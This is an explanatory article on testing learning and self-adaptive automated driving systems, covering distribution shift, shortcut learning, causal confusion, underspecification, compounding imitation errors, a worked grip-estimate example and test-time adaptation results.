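# Testing self-adaptive learning systems in automated vehicles, and why a passed test may not hold elsewhere

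## What does it mean for a car to learn or adapt, and why does that worry testers?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is on, without a person supervising. SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (driving wherever a human could), and an ADS is level 3 or higher. Driver-assistance products, which steer and brake but need a human to watch the road, are below level 3. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developers intend it to work. A robotaxi's ODD might include the streets of one city and exclude snow.

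Developers train much of the software in such a system on recorded and simulated driving rather than writing its rules by hand, and some vehicles keep adjusting parts of it on the road. This creates two problems for testers. Learned behaviour may fail in conditions unlike those in the training data, and behaviour that keeps changing may gradually come to differ from what they observed. The two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

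### How driving software learns and drives

A learned driving program is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. If *x* is the input (camera images, speed, a route), *θ* the parameters and *a* the output (a steering angle, a planned path), then *a* = *f*(*x*; *θ*). Training is a search for values of *θ* that give good outputs over a large set of examples.

ALVINN, an early road-following system from Carnegie Mellon University, is a very small example of this kind of learning. Its neural network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. These fed four intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, each representing a different curvature of the vehicle's path. The network was trained on camera images recorded while a person drove, each paired with the steering angle at that moment. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections between units until the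 network's output came close to the driver's steering.

Copying a driver in this way is imitation learning. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the program drives, receives rewards and penalties for the results, and training shifts *θ* towards whatever earned more. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists these two as the most prominent approaches to training a driving system as a single whole. With either one, the system can develop behaviour that no one wrote code for. In the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*, a driver-assistance system, the company comma.ai reported that its driving model had learned to obey traffic lights and stop signs without being explicitly told about them. Testers cannot look up a rule for when that model will stop at a red light, so they have to run it to find out.

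Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), in a review of testing and AI in vehicles, describe automated driving as a series of stages. Localisation places the vehicle on a digital map. Perception identifies other road users and the fixed parts of the scene, and prediction estimates where those road users will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. They find that AI dominates in localisation, perception and planning and matters somewhat less in control. Errors in one stage carry through to later ones. If perception places a cyclist two metres from their actual position, planning may produce a path that would have been safe had the cyclist been where perception placed them.

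Designs differ in how far they separate these stages. A modular system uses separate programs with readable results between them, while an end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into driving output. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, uses a design between the two. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, with a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks, because even the largest models hallucinate and those errors have physical consequences in a moving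 car. He is describing rivals' products, so his warning deserves some scepticism. The difference still matters to testers, because readable stages help them determine whether the system missed a cyclist or detected the cyclist but predicted their path badly.

### Four ways for the software to change, or not

Whether a car "learns" depends on when *θ* changes, and who or what changes it.

In the simplest case, the software is frozen, meaning that developers train it once and then leave it unchanged. A trained ALVINN-style network is an example. It may steer differently from one day to the next, but only because the images differ; the same image always gives the same output. Software changes cannot make a test of frozen software out of date, but the test can still mislead if its conditions were too narrow.

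Most talk of robotaxis "learning from experience" refers to central retraining rather than learning in the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how an evaluation program, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and uses them as training data. It then tests the retrained software in simulation and releases it only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Between releases, the software in each car does not change. Testers therefore face a series of different systems under one name. For this reason, Baldini (2020), in *Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV)*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, wants a re-evaluation before each update to cover all the existing functions as well as the changed ones.

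A vehicle may also keep nearly all of its software fixed and adjust a few numbers as it drives. Road grip is a good example. The friction coefficient *μ* sets the largest force a tyre can pass to the road for a given load; it is about 1 on dry asphalt and perhaps 0.3 on ice. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, simulated a car on a 2,411-metre circuit with a short dry start followed by patches of *μ* = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. They compared four controllers:

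| Grip value in the controller | Result on the simulated circuit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 (dry) | Crashed after 200 m, on the first slippery patch |
| Fixed at 0.6 (wet) | Crashed after 262 m, on the same patch |
| Fixed at 0.3 (ice) | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Starts at 1.0, then estimated while driving | Finished in 153.2 s |

The adaptive controller has to keep its grip estimate between 0.2 and 1.05. When the measurements stop fitting the tyre model, as happens when a tyre starts to slide, a monitor also suspends the learning and gradually lowers the estimate.

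All of this happened in simulation, but cars that people own already make similar adjustments. openpilot includes a program, torqued, that learns during driving how strongly each car responds to steering commands, which varies with tyre wear, tyre pressure and road quality. It saves the learned values at the end of a route and starts the next route with them. A related module, in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, limits its learned steering ratio to between half and twice the nominal value.

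Even this modest kind of learning complicates a test, because the result depends on where the car has been. Two identical cars may enter the same bend with different grip estimates because one came from a wet road and the other from a dry one. The usual estimators work from acceleration and wheel speeds, and *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) points out that the available grip becomes apparent only near the tyres' limit. A gentle test lap might therefore barely change the estimate.

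In-use learning means that a vehicle's software changes its own parameters or behaviour from experience in operation. The grip estimate is a narrow instance, while in the full form the driving behaviour itself can change. Watch-and-Learn-Net, a 2021 research system by Geisslinger, Karle, Betz and Lienkamp that *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites, applies the idea to prediction. It is self-supervised, which means that it learns from the data itself and not from human labels. A network can forecast where a neighbouring car will be, then correct itself against where the car actually went. Baldini describes a broader version that researchers have proposed, in which reinforcement learning continues after sale and feedback from the road recalibrates the network's weights. By contrast, both of Waymo's accounts place validation after retraining and before deployment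 on the road.

"Self-adaptive" is a wider term than any of these. A self-adaptive system changes its behaviour at run time in response to its surroundings or its own state, with or without learning. In their 2017 position paper *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey give the example of a car that automatically slows to 20 miles per hour near a school. A fixed rule can do that, and a tester can check it like any other rule.

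### Should a vehicle learn in use at all?

Engineers asked what it means for a car to learn before they asked how to test one that does. The argument for learning cars starts with human drivers, who pass a test as beginners and then keep learning for decades without being re-examined on each new habit. An automated driving system (ADS) that replaces the driver also removes this ability to learn, unless its software provides it. Roads and traffic change too, and one vehicle can instantly copy what another has learned, which human drivers cannot do.

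If a driver-assistance product learns a bad habit, the driver can correct it, at least in principle, but an automated driving system (ADS) has no driver to do so. Validating software is difficult even when it stays the same. Software that revises itself on the road would also need some way of judging whether each revision is safe. Crashes should be too rare to use for this, and the usual substitutes, such as the time left before a collision at current speeds, tend to leave out the weather and sensor errors.

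One compromise is to limit how far the system can adapt. Vassev and Hinchey propose a set range of adaptation that only a human may change, and within which safety properties must always hold. The limits on the grip estimate are an example. This approach works well for one or two physical quantities with known extremes. It is much less clear how to apply it to a network with millions of weights, where a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Vassev and Hinchey themselves hold that no adaptation can be completely safe, though they argue this from principle and report no experiment.

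### Where testers test

Baldini compares three test environments, mainly by how much each lets the tester control.

| Environment | What the tester controls | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Everything, including weather and traffic | Runs many scenarios cheaply; the tester knows exactly what was in the scene | Simulated sensors, brakes and other parts may not match the real ones |
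| Closed track | Timing, positions, obstacles, road layout | Repeats a scenario with a real vehicle and allows precise measurement of errors | Costs a lot and covers few situations |
| Public road | Very little | Turns up situations that nobody planned | Endangers other people; no run repeats exactly; the true state of the scene is harder to establish |

Baldini recommends that type approval, an authority's certification of a vehicle type before sale, draw on all three methods, because each is weak where another is strong. Simulation would cover most of the scenarios, subject to the reality gap, the difference between the results of a simulated test and the corresponding real one.

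Repeatability counts as a strength throughout this comparison, and it is one for software that does not learn in use. If a car brakes too late, engineers can change the software, run the identical scenario again and see whether the change helped. But a vehicle that learns in use may learn from the first run, so the second run may not test the same system.

### The worry, and how much stands behind it

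Knauss, Schröder and colleagues (2017) reported this worry in *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles*. They asked professional testers of safety functions, and researchers in related areas, what the industry would have to solve to test automated vehicles. They held four focus groups with 11 people in Sweden in autumn 2015, then 15 interviews between May and October 2016 with participants from Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and China. The researchers broke their notes into more than 1,000 short statements and sorted these into 13 challenges.

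The practice that the participants described was orderly. For release tests on a proving ground, manufacturers took the most common patterns from accident data and staged them, with driving robots and soft dummy targets among the tools. Under the heading of AI and adaptation, Knauss and colleagues explain why this would not be enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated vehicles will enter surroundings that nobody observed during development, so their functions will rely on data that they collect at run time.
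2. They will keep learning from these data and will sometimes change their behaviour, so they will not always behave deterministically.
3. This can happen during testing as well. A vehicle may learn what is right and wrong in a test, and pass the next time.
4. The new behaviour may appear only in surroundings like the test site. In what the authors call a "similar but different environment" the result may not be the same.
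5. Simple scenarios are therefore insufficient, and testers need complex ones that are less deterministic and have more degrees of freedom.
6. Testing also has to continue after delivery and look for the effects of learning.

A car's behaviour can differ between a test and the road without the car recognising the test or cheating. For example, a car with torqued-style learning might run wide in a bend on its first lap of a test track, then hold its lane once its steering values settle over the next few laps. Those values suit that surface and those tyres, and may be slightly off on another road until the learner adjusts them. The effect is probably small when the system learns only a few bounded numbers, but full in-use learning has no such built-in limit.

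A learning vehicle can be deterministic, in that the same scenario and the same history always give the same result, and still look erratic to a tester who resets the scenario but not the history. Restoring the software to its saved state before every run would make the tests repeatable, but the results would then describe the vehicle as it left the factory rather than one that a customer has driven for a year.

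The most important claim is the one about similar surroundings, and it does not depend on in-use learning. Frozen software can pick up equally narrow behaviour during training. Central retraining can also produce it. If developers retrain after every failed test and then run the same test again, they are repeating the loop that Knauss and colleagues describe, except that engineers are part of it. Of the two remedies, varied scenarios make narrow behaviour easier to expose, but only continued testing can cover changes that come after the test.

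The study is weak evidence on this point. Because the subject was sensitive and they feared refusals, Knauss and colleagues invited only their own contacts, a convenience sample, and took notes instead of recording. One author did the analysis, and a second coded a sample of it, confirming all 13 challenges and finding two further topics. One focus group had only one member because the other participants cancelled. More importantly, the study reports what experts expected and includes no actual case of a vehicle that learned to pass a test and then failed elsewhere. It also does not report how many participants raised that possibility.

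Testing of AI and self-adaptation was also among the least mentioned of the 13 challenges, and only one of the ten publications used for comparison covered it. These low counts are limited evidence against the worry, because even the least mentioned challenge was raised by at least seven participants, and people testing emergency braking in 2015 had little reason to have encountered a car that learned. Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) similarly lists non-deterministic algorithms and inductive learning, meaning learning from examples, among five major challenge areas. But this is also expert judgement, and inductive learning applies as much to frozen software as to software that keeps changing.

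The proposed remedy has a drawback, because less deterministic scenarios are harder to repeat, and a single pass or failure is then weaker evidence about the vehicle. The same group of researchers had already run into this problem. *Towards state-of-the-art and future trends in testing of active safety systems*, by Knauss, Berger and Eriksson, drew on the four focus groups and the proceedings of an active safety conference. It found a need for more complex scenarios in realistic settings, and also for more automation to make tests more repeatable.

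The forecast that automated vehicles would continuously learn on the road has held up less well than the rest, at least judging by Waymo. The claim about similar surroundings does not depend on that forecast. Testers can also check the claim fairly directly by running frozen software in two places that look much alike and comparing how it drives in each.

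## Why can software that passed a test behave differently in a similar place?

If a car with frozen software yields at one crossing but drives through another that looks much like it, something in the input must have differed. The difference could be one a person might not notice, such as a lower sun or an unfamiliar make of barrier. Training can leave software sensitive to such differences for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same failure. If the software learns in use, its parameters may also have changed between the two places.

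### Changed inputs and changed answers

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested the software and those in which people use it. Often only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer to any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a network trained on clear days may be used in fog, where pedestrians look paler and blurrier but the car should still stop for them.

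Sometimes the correct behavior also changes. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so a car on an empty road without markings should drive on opposite sides in the two cities, even if the camera images are almost identical. More training images of fog would probably help the network handle fog, but more images of Boston would not help it keep left in Singapore, because it has no input that identifies the city.

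Covariate shift is the easier case, at least in theory. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) cites Shimodaira (2000) on when old data are enough to estimate the error in a new place. This requires both covariate shift and overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in the new place could also have occurred in the old one. The developer can then give more weight to the old examples that are typical of the new place. Driving can easily break the overlap condition. *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach* (Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist) gives the example of a system that learned only from city traffic and then has to recognise animals and fallen trees in the countryside. If the city images contain no fallen trees, reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

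In practice, these changes occur together. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) lists sensor noise, calibration, the behaviour of other road users and the biases of particular datasets among the sources of shift. According to this survey, driving models that do well on familiar data often perform much worse when the data change.

### A limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can get. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, and a family of models from which training picks one. For every model in the family:

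error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + ½*d* + *λ*

The error is the share of inputs for which the model gives the wrong answer. The divergence *d* measures how different the two places are for this family of models. Two models from the family may disagree more often in one place than in the other, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those two rates of disagreement, over all possible pairs. *λ* is the lowest sum of the error in the old place and the error in the new one that any single model in the family can achieve.

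Suppose a model errs on 2% of inputs at the test site. The pair of models whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two places disagrees on 5% of inputs at the test site and 35% in the new town, so ½*d* is 0.30. The best single model errs on 1% of inputs in each place, so *λ* is 0.02. The bound is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.34, so the model's error in the new town could be anywhere from zero to 34%.

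In the new town, the model can be wrong only when the best single model is wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree at most ½*d* more often there than at the test site, where they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds proves the formula.

The two extra terms roughly match the two kinds of shift, with *d* reflecting changed inputs and *λ* reflecting changed answers. Testers could in principle estimate *d* from unlabelled footage, because it doesn't depend on the right answers. If the images of that empty road were identical in Boston and Singapore, any model that was right in one city would be wrong in the other. Its two errors would always add up to 1, so *λ* would be 1 and the bound would not rule out any error rate.

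The bound can seldom be used to calculate a limit on a driving model's error. Estimating *λ* requires correct answers for data from the new place, and anyone who has those can measure the model's error there directly. Computing *d* requires a search over all pairs of models, which is intractable for neural networks, and Breitholtz and Johansson point out that an approximate search gives a value that may be too low. A bound calculated from such a value could be lower than the model's actual error, so it would not be a safety guarantee.

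The full theorem also adds a margin for estimating *d* from a limited sample. This margin grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can sort into yes and no in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 million and a billion unlabelled images from each place, the margin is about 2.6, which is more than the highest possible error rate of 1. Driving networks commonly have tens of millions of parameters, and the VC dimension tends to grow at least as fast as the parameter count.

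Breitholtz and Johansson tried to make bounds of this kind informative. They computed four of the more promising ones for two tasks, recognising digits and classifying X-rays, which they had designed to satisfy both covariate shift and overlap. All four gave uninformative values above 1 on both tasks. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to build a better starting point for the calculation. But driving is a much harder problem than recognising digits. A planner chooses among many acceptable paths, and its average error may be low even if it makes an error with every cyclist it meets.

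### Shortcuts that pay off in training

How the software behaves in a new place depends largely on which cues its model picked up in training. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not the reason for it. The best-known account of this idea is by Geirhos and colleagues (2020). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) summarises their point that many models can do well on familiar data, but only some of them solve the problem in the intended way.

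In one medical case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks were informative because a doctor had already judged those spots to be dangerous, so a network that ignored the marks would have scored worse. But when a doctor uses the network to help decide whether a spot is dangerous, there may be no marks.

Driving software can learn a similar rule from construction cones. If nearly every cone in the training data stands in front of a blocked lane, changing lanes whenever a cone appears works very well. The rule fails when the cone is in the next lane. *Fail2Drive*, a simulator benchmark (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), includes this situation.

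More tests of the same kind will not expose a shortcut, because the cue the software relies on works in those tests too. A tester has to separate the cue from what it usually indicates. If the cue is a traffic cone, for instance, the tester can move the cone and leave everything else unchanged.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Imitation learning is prone to a shortcut in which a network treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause, because the driver's actions affect what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings, but the dashboard is masked out for one of them. Both match the driver closely in training. On the road, the network without the dashboard view brakes for pedestrians.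 The other has more information but drives worse, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes.

An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the software makes ten decisions a second. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong twice in 600 decisions, once when the braking starts and once when it ends. It agrees with the driver 99.7% of the time, but a car that followed it would never begin to brake. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

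The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose by adding the previous action to the inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but played worse.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues rely on results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions on average (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), though the counts varied widely. Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion, but the pattern fits that explanation.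 De Haan and colleagues also found other driving studies in which a history of past states hurt performance.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find the subset that drives best. To find it, developers can score the network's driving or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods add information to the original recordings, which cannot in general show what caused the driver to act. The problem was still open in 2025, when *GABRIL* proposed using records of where people looked to guide what the network attends to.

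### Equal scores, different software

D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a network can differ a great deal, because the training data don't fully determine what the network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. By contrast, if a shortcut works in training, one would expect every retrained copy to have much the same flaw.

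To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary and heavily altered images.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
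| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The lower averages reflect ordinary distribution shift, but the spread among the copies points to underspecification. Copies that scored almost the same on ordinary images differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of how well it would handle pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

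The same thing happened with ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. Their accuracy varied more from copy to copy on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Two copies had nearly identical confidence patterns on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the fifth.

These examples come from image recognition and medicine, and the alterations to the ordinary images were severe, so the numbers are a poor guide to how far two driving systems would diverge. The same mechanism should still apply to driving software. If one release recognises cyclists mainly by their wheels and another by the rider's outline, both could get the same score on every test scenario where the wheels are visible, but the first could miss a cyclist whose panniers hide them. For a company that retrains its software centrally, an unchanged score is therefore weak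 evidence that a new release will behave like the old one in places the test did not cover.

Retraining can also help diagnose a failure. If several copies trained with different seeds all fail in the same way, the training data probably favour a shortcut. If only some fail, the data probably didn't determine which rule the software learned.

### Small errors in a closed loop

The way a car drives affects the images its cameras capture next. If the car steers a little too far left, the next image comes from a position slightly to the left of any that the human driver took, where the network has less training data to rely on. A closed-loop test includes this effect because the software's actions change what it encounters next, whereas an open-loop test omits it because it only compares the software's outputs with a recording.

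Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast such errors can add up. Suppose that a network makes a wrong decision with probability *ε* per step in the situations that the expert meets. A drive lasts *T* steps, and each step costs somewhere between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then:

expected cost of the network ≤ expected cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

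The square comes from errors that the car never recovers from. The chance that its first error comes at any given step is at most *ε*. In the worst case, that step and every later one carry a penalty of 1, so the total penalty is *T* if the first error comes at step 1, *T* − 1 if it comes at step 2, and so on down to 1. Multiplied by *ε*, these totals add up to *εT*(*T* + 1)/2, which is no more than *T*²*ε*.

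With ten decisions a second and one error in 10,000 decisions, the limit on the extra cost, *T*²*ε*, is 1 for a ten-second drive and 36 for a one-minute drive. If every error stayed separate and added a cost of 1, the expected cost would rise only from 0.01 to 0.06.

This is a worst case, and most driving errors are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound that depends on how recoverable they are. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and let *ε* now be the network's error rate in the situations that its own driving brings about. The extra cost is then at most *uTε*, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive. The value of *u* is small if a wrong decision can only make the car drift ten centimetres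 in a wide lane, and large if it can send the car off a mountain road.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the network on situations that its own driving leads to. The network drives, an expert labels the right action at each point, and the developers add these examples to the training data and train the network again. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering from images in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*.

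*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a harsher result for outputs that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. The error from copying an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look benign. The paper also proves that copying avoids this growth if the expert's examples are spread widely enough.

Compounding makes a small difference between two places hard to detect in short tests. If a new street doubled the error rate from one in 10,000 decisions to two, a ten-second run would contain an error about 2% of the time instead of 1%, and a few dozen runs would be too few to show the difference. On a long route, the same difference could matter a great deal. Compounding also makes the Ben-David bound less applicable to driving, because the inputs a car receives in a new town depend partly on how its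 own software drives there.

### A car that learns the test track

Everything so far applies to software that doesn't change during use. A car that adjusts itself can also learn behavior during the test that suits only the test conditions, a concern Knauss and colleagues raised. The invented example below, with only one learned number, shows how this can happen.

The car stores an estimate *m* of the road's grip. After each stop it measures the true grip and corrects *m* by 20% of the error:

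new *m* = *m* + 0.2 × (measured grip − *m*)

The grip estimate starts at a cautious 0.5, and the dry test track has a grip of 0.9. Each run removes 20% of the remaining error, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58 after the first run and 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ after *n* runs. After ten runs, it is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.107 = 0.857.

The car uses *m* to decide when to brake. From a speed *v*, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*mg*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this is 400/(19.62 × *m*), or about 20.39/*m* metres. In the test, the car fails if it hits an obstacle on the track or starts to brake more than 30 metres from it. The test's designers set the second condition to discourage needlessly early braking.

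| Dry runs completed | Grip estimate | Planned stopping distance | Result of the next dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 40.8 m | Fails, brakes too early |
| 1 | 0.580 | 35.2 m | Fails, brakes too early |
| 3 | 0.695 | 29.3 m | Passes |
| 10 | 0.857 | 23.8 m | Passes |

On the dry track the car needs 22.7 m to stop, so after ten runs it stops with about a metre to spare. Then it drives onto a wet road with a grip of 0.5, where it needs 20.39/0.5 = 40.8 m. It still starts to brake 23.8 m before the obstacle, which is 17 m too late. When it reaches the obstacle, the square of its speed is 400 − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 23.8, or about 167, so its speed is 12.9 m/s (46 km/h). Before it had learned anything, the car would have failed the test but would have just managed to stop on the wet road.

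Learning on the wet road does not fix this quickly. Even after ten wet stops without a crash, the car's estimate would have fallen only to 0.538. It would plan to stop in 37.9 m but need almost three metres more. The estimate approaches the true value from above, so without a safety margin the planned distance is always slightly too short.

Testers could catch this fault by adding a wet run straight after the ten dry ones, with the learned value left in place. Resetting the software before each run would hide the fault, because the car would then start with a value of 0.5 and stop in time.

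Preventing the error is harder than exposing it. Limiting the estimate to a fixed range, such as the 0.2 to 1.05 in the controller by Zhou and colleagues, would not help, because 0.857 is well inside that range. Accepting an update only if it fits the latest stop better would not help either, because all ten dry updates pass that check.

A better safeguard is for the car to discard its dry-road estimate when it reaches a surface it has not yet measured. It could return to 0.5 whenever its rain sensor or cameras indicate a different surface. It has to do this before it brakes, since a measurement taken during an emergency stop comes too late. The car will then brake early on every new surface until it has relearned the grip. This test penalises early braking, so a developer who tunes the car to the test would have a reason to remove the safeguard.

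Real braking is more complicated than this example, and a good estimator would lower its value much faster once the tyres began to slide. But real systems, like the one in the example, use a learned value that is right for the place where the car learned it.

### What narrows the gap

More varied training data help with several of these problems. Including cones in harmless positions makes the cone shortcut less reliable during training, and recordings of a car recovering from the edge of its lane show the network how to correct its own drift. Developers can also produce variety in simulation. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) describes domain randomisation, which randomly varies the visual attributes of simulated scenes so that their range overlaps with reality. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) credits the method to Tobin and colleagues and describes a simpler approach, training on simulated and real data together,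 as frequently effective. Both methods depend on developers including the right kind of variety. Random lighting, for example, will not remove the cone shortcut if every cone still stands in front of a blocked lane.

Another option is to adapt the software to the new place before using it there. *RoCA* (2025) did this for driving models moved between Boston and Singapore, using nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In such work, researchers often measure the path error, which is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, and the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision.

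On turns, a model called SparseDrive had a path error of 1.06 m and a collision rate of 0.28% after it was moved from Boston to Singapore. A different training method lowered these to 0.94 m and 0.19% without adapting the model to Singapore. Adapting it on Singapore data, without using human drivers' paths as a guide, lowered them further, to 0.80 m and 0.10%. Ordinary retraining on the human paths gave a similar path error, 0.79 m, but about twice the collision rate.

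Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the model while it is running. It is a form of in-use learning, and by far the most developed example is the method of Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. For each new camera frame, it works roughly as follows:

1. It computes a penalty with two parts. One part is higher when the model's object detection is less certain. The other is the distance between where the model had predicted the car would be by now and where the car actually is.
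2. It adjusts a small set of parameters to reduce this penalty.
3. It limits each adjusted parameter to within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values.
4. It checks whether the adjusted model would have predicted the car's latest position better, and otherwise restores the previous values.

The method changes very few of the network's parameters. The paper's abstract gives an average of 0.11%, but the counts in the paper work out to about 0.01%. In a model called UniAD, for example, the method changes 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters. Each adaptation takes an average of 19.9 milliseconds on data-centre hardware.

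Fang and colleagues tested six models on images with heavy artificial noise. They report that adaptation reversed, on average, 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collisions caused by the noise. For UniAD, noise raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation brought it down to 0.72%.

One of the six models somewhat inflates the average recovery for path error. Noise had added only about two centimetres to its error, and the method removed almost all of that, which counts as a 94.8% recovery. Without that model, the average is about 25%. The average recovery was 57.6% for path error and 23.3% for collisions in fog, and 26.0% and 19.9% in snow.

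The researchers also ran a test without artificial noise, which is more relevant to how software behaves in similar places. They trained SparseDrive only on data from Boston and then ran it on recordings from three parts of Singapore.

| Place | Path error before adaptation | After | Collision rate before adaptation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | not tested | 0.01% | not tested |
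| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation helped everywhere, but most of the gap to Boston remained. The gains also varied a lot between neighbourhoods of the same city, so a good result in One-North would have been a poor predictor of the result in Holland Village.

Adaptation sometimes failed to help or made results worse. When Fang and colleagues blurred the images and also corrupted the car's own position by about four metres and its heading by about ten degrees, adaptation no longer reduced UniAD's path error, although it still reduced collisions. With the check in step 4 switched off, UniAD had slightly more collisions under heavy noise with adaptation than without it (0.96% against 0.95%). With all the stabilising steps removed, SparseDrive's path error rose during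 one stretch of frames by 27.5% of the increase the noise had already caused. Even the complete method made results worse in some scenes.

Most of these tests used recordings, in which the model's plans had no effect on where the car went. The closed-loop evidence comes from ten simulated routes with heavy image noise. All five models tested there improved their overall driving score. One of them, TransFuser++, collided on four routes instead of seven, while two others collided as often as before. Where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted score, so these results are probably better than a user should expect.

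The experiments also don't cover the situation in the grip example. On the recorded drives, the method returns to its original parameters at the start of every scene, so nothing it learns carries over from one short recording to the next. That reset is a sensible safeguard, but it means nobody has seen what the method would do after a month of dry roads, or on returning to Boston after a long stay in Singapore. The closest test made the image contrast stronger for ten frames and then weaker for ten, and adaptation still helped. Fang and colleagues leave for future work the question of when a car should start, pause and resume adapting.

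## How much do driving models lose when only the situation changes?

Until recently, simulation tests seldom measured this loss, because they used the same kinds of scenario that the driving models had trained on. Most of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator in which software drives a virtual car through towns with traffic and pedestrians. Older CARLA benchmarks used a few long routes, and their scores varied a lot from run to run. In 2024, *Bench2Drive* introduced 220 short routes, each containing one scenario from 44 categories. Short routes make it easier to tell why a car failed, but a model can still do well by memorizing what CARLA's construction sites look like.

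Gerstenecker and colleagues released *Fail2Drive* in April 2026 to find out how much of a good score depends on such familiarity.

### One change at a time

*Fail2Drive* has 100 pairs of routes in a single large CARLA town. The routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic settings, but the second introduces one change. The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario. In one class, an animal crosses the road where CARLA would normally have a pedestrian.

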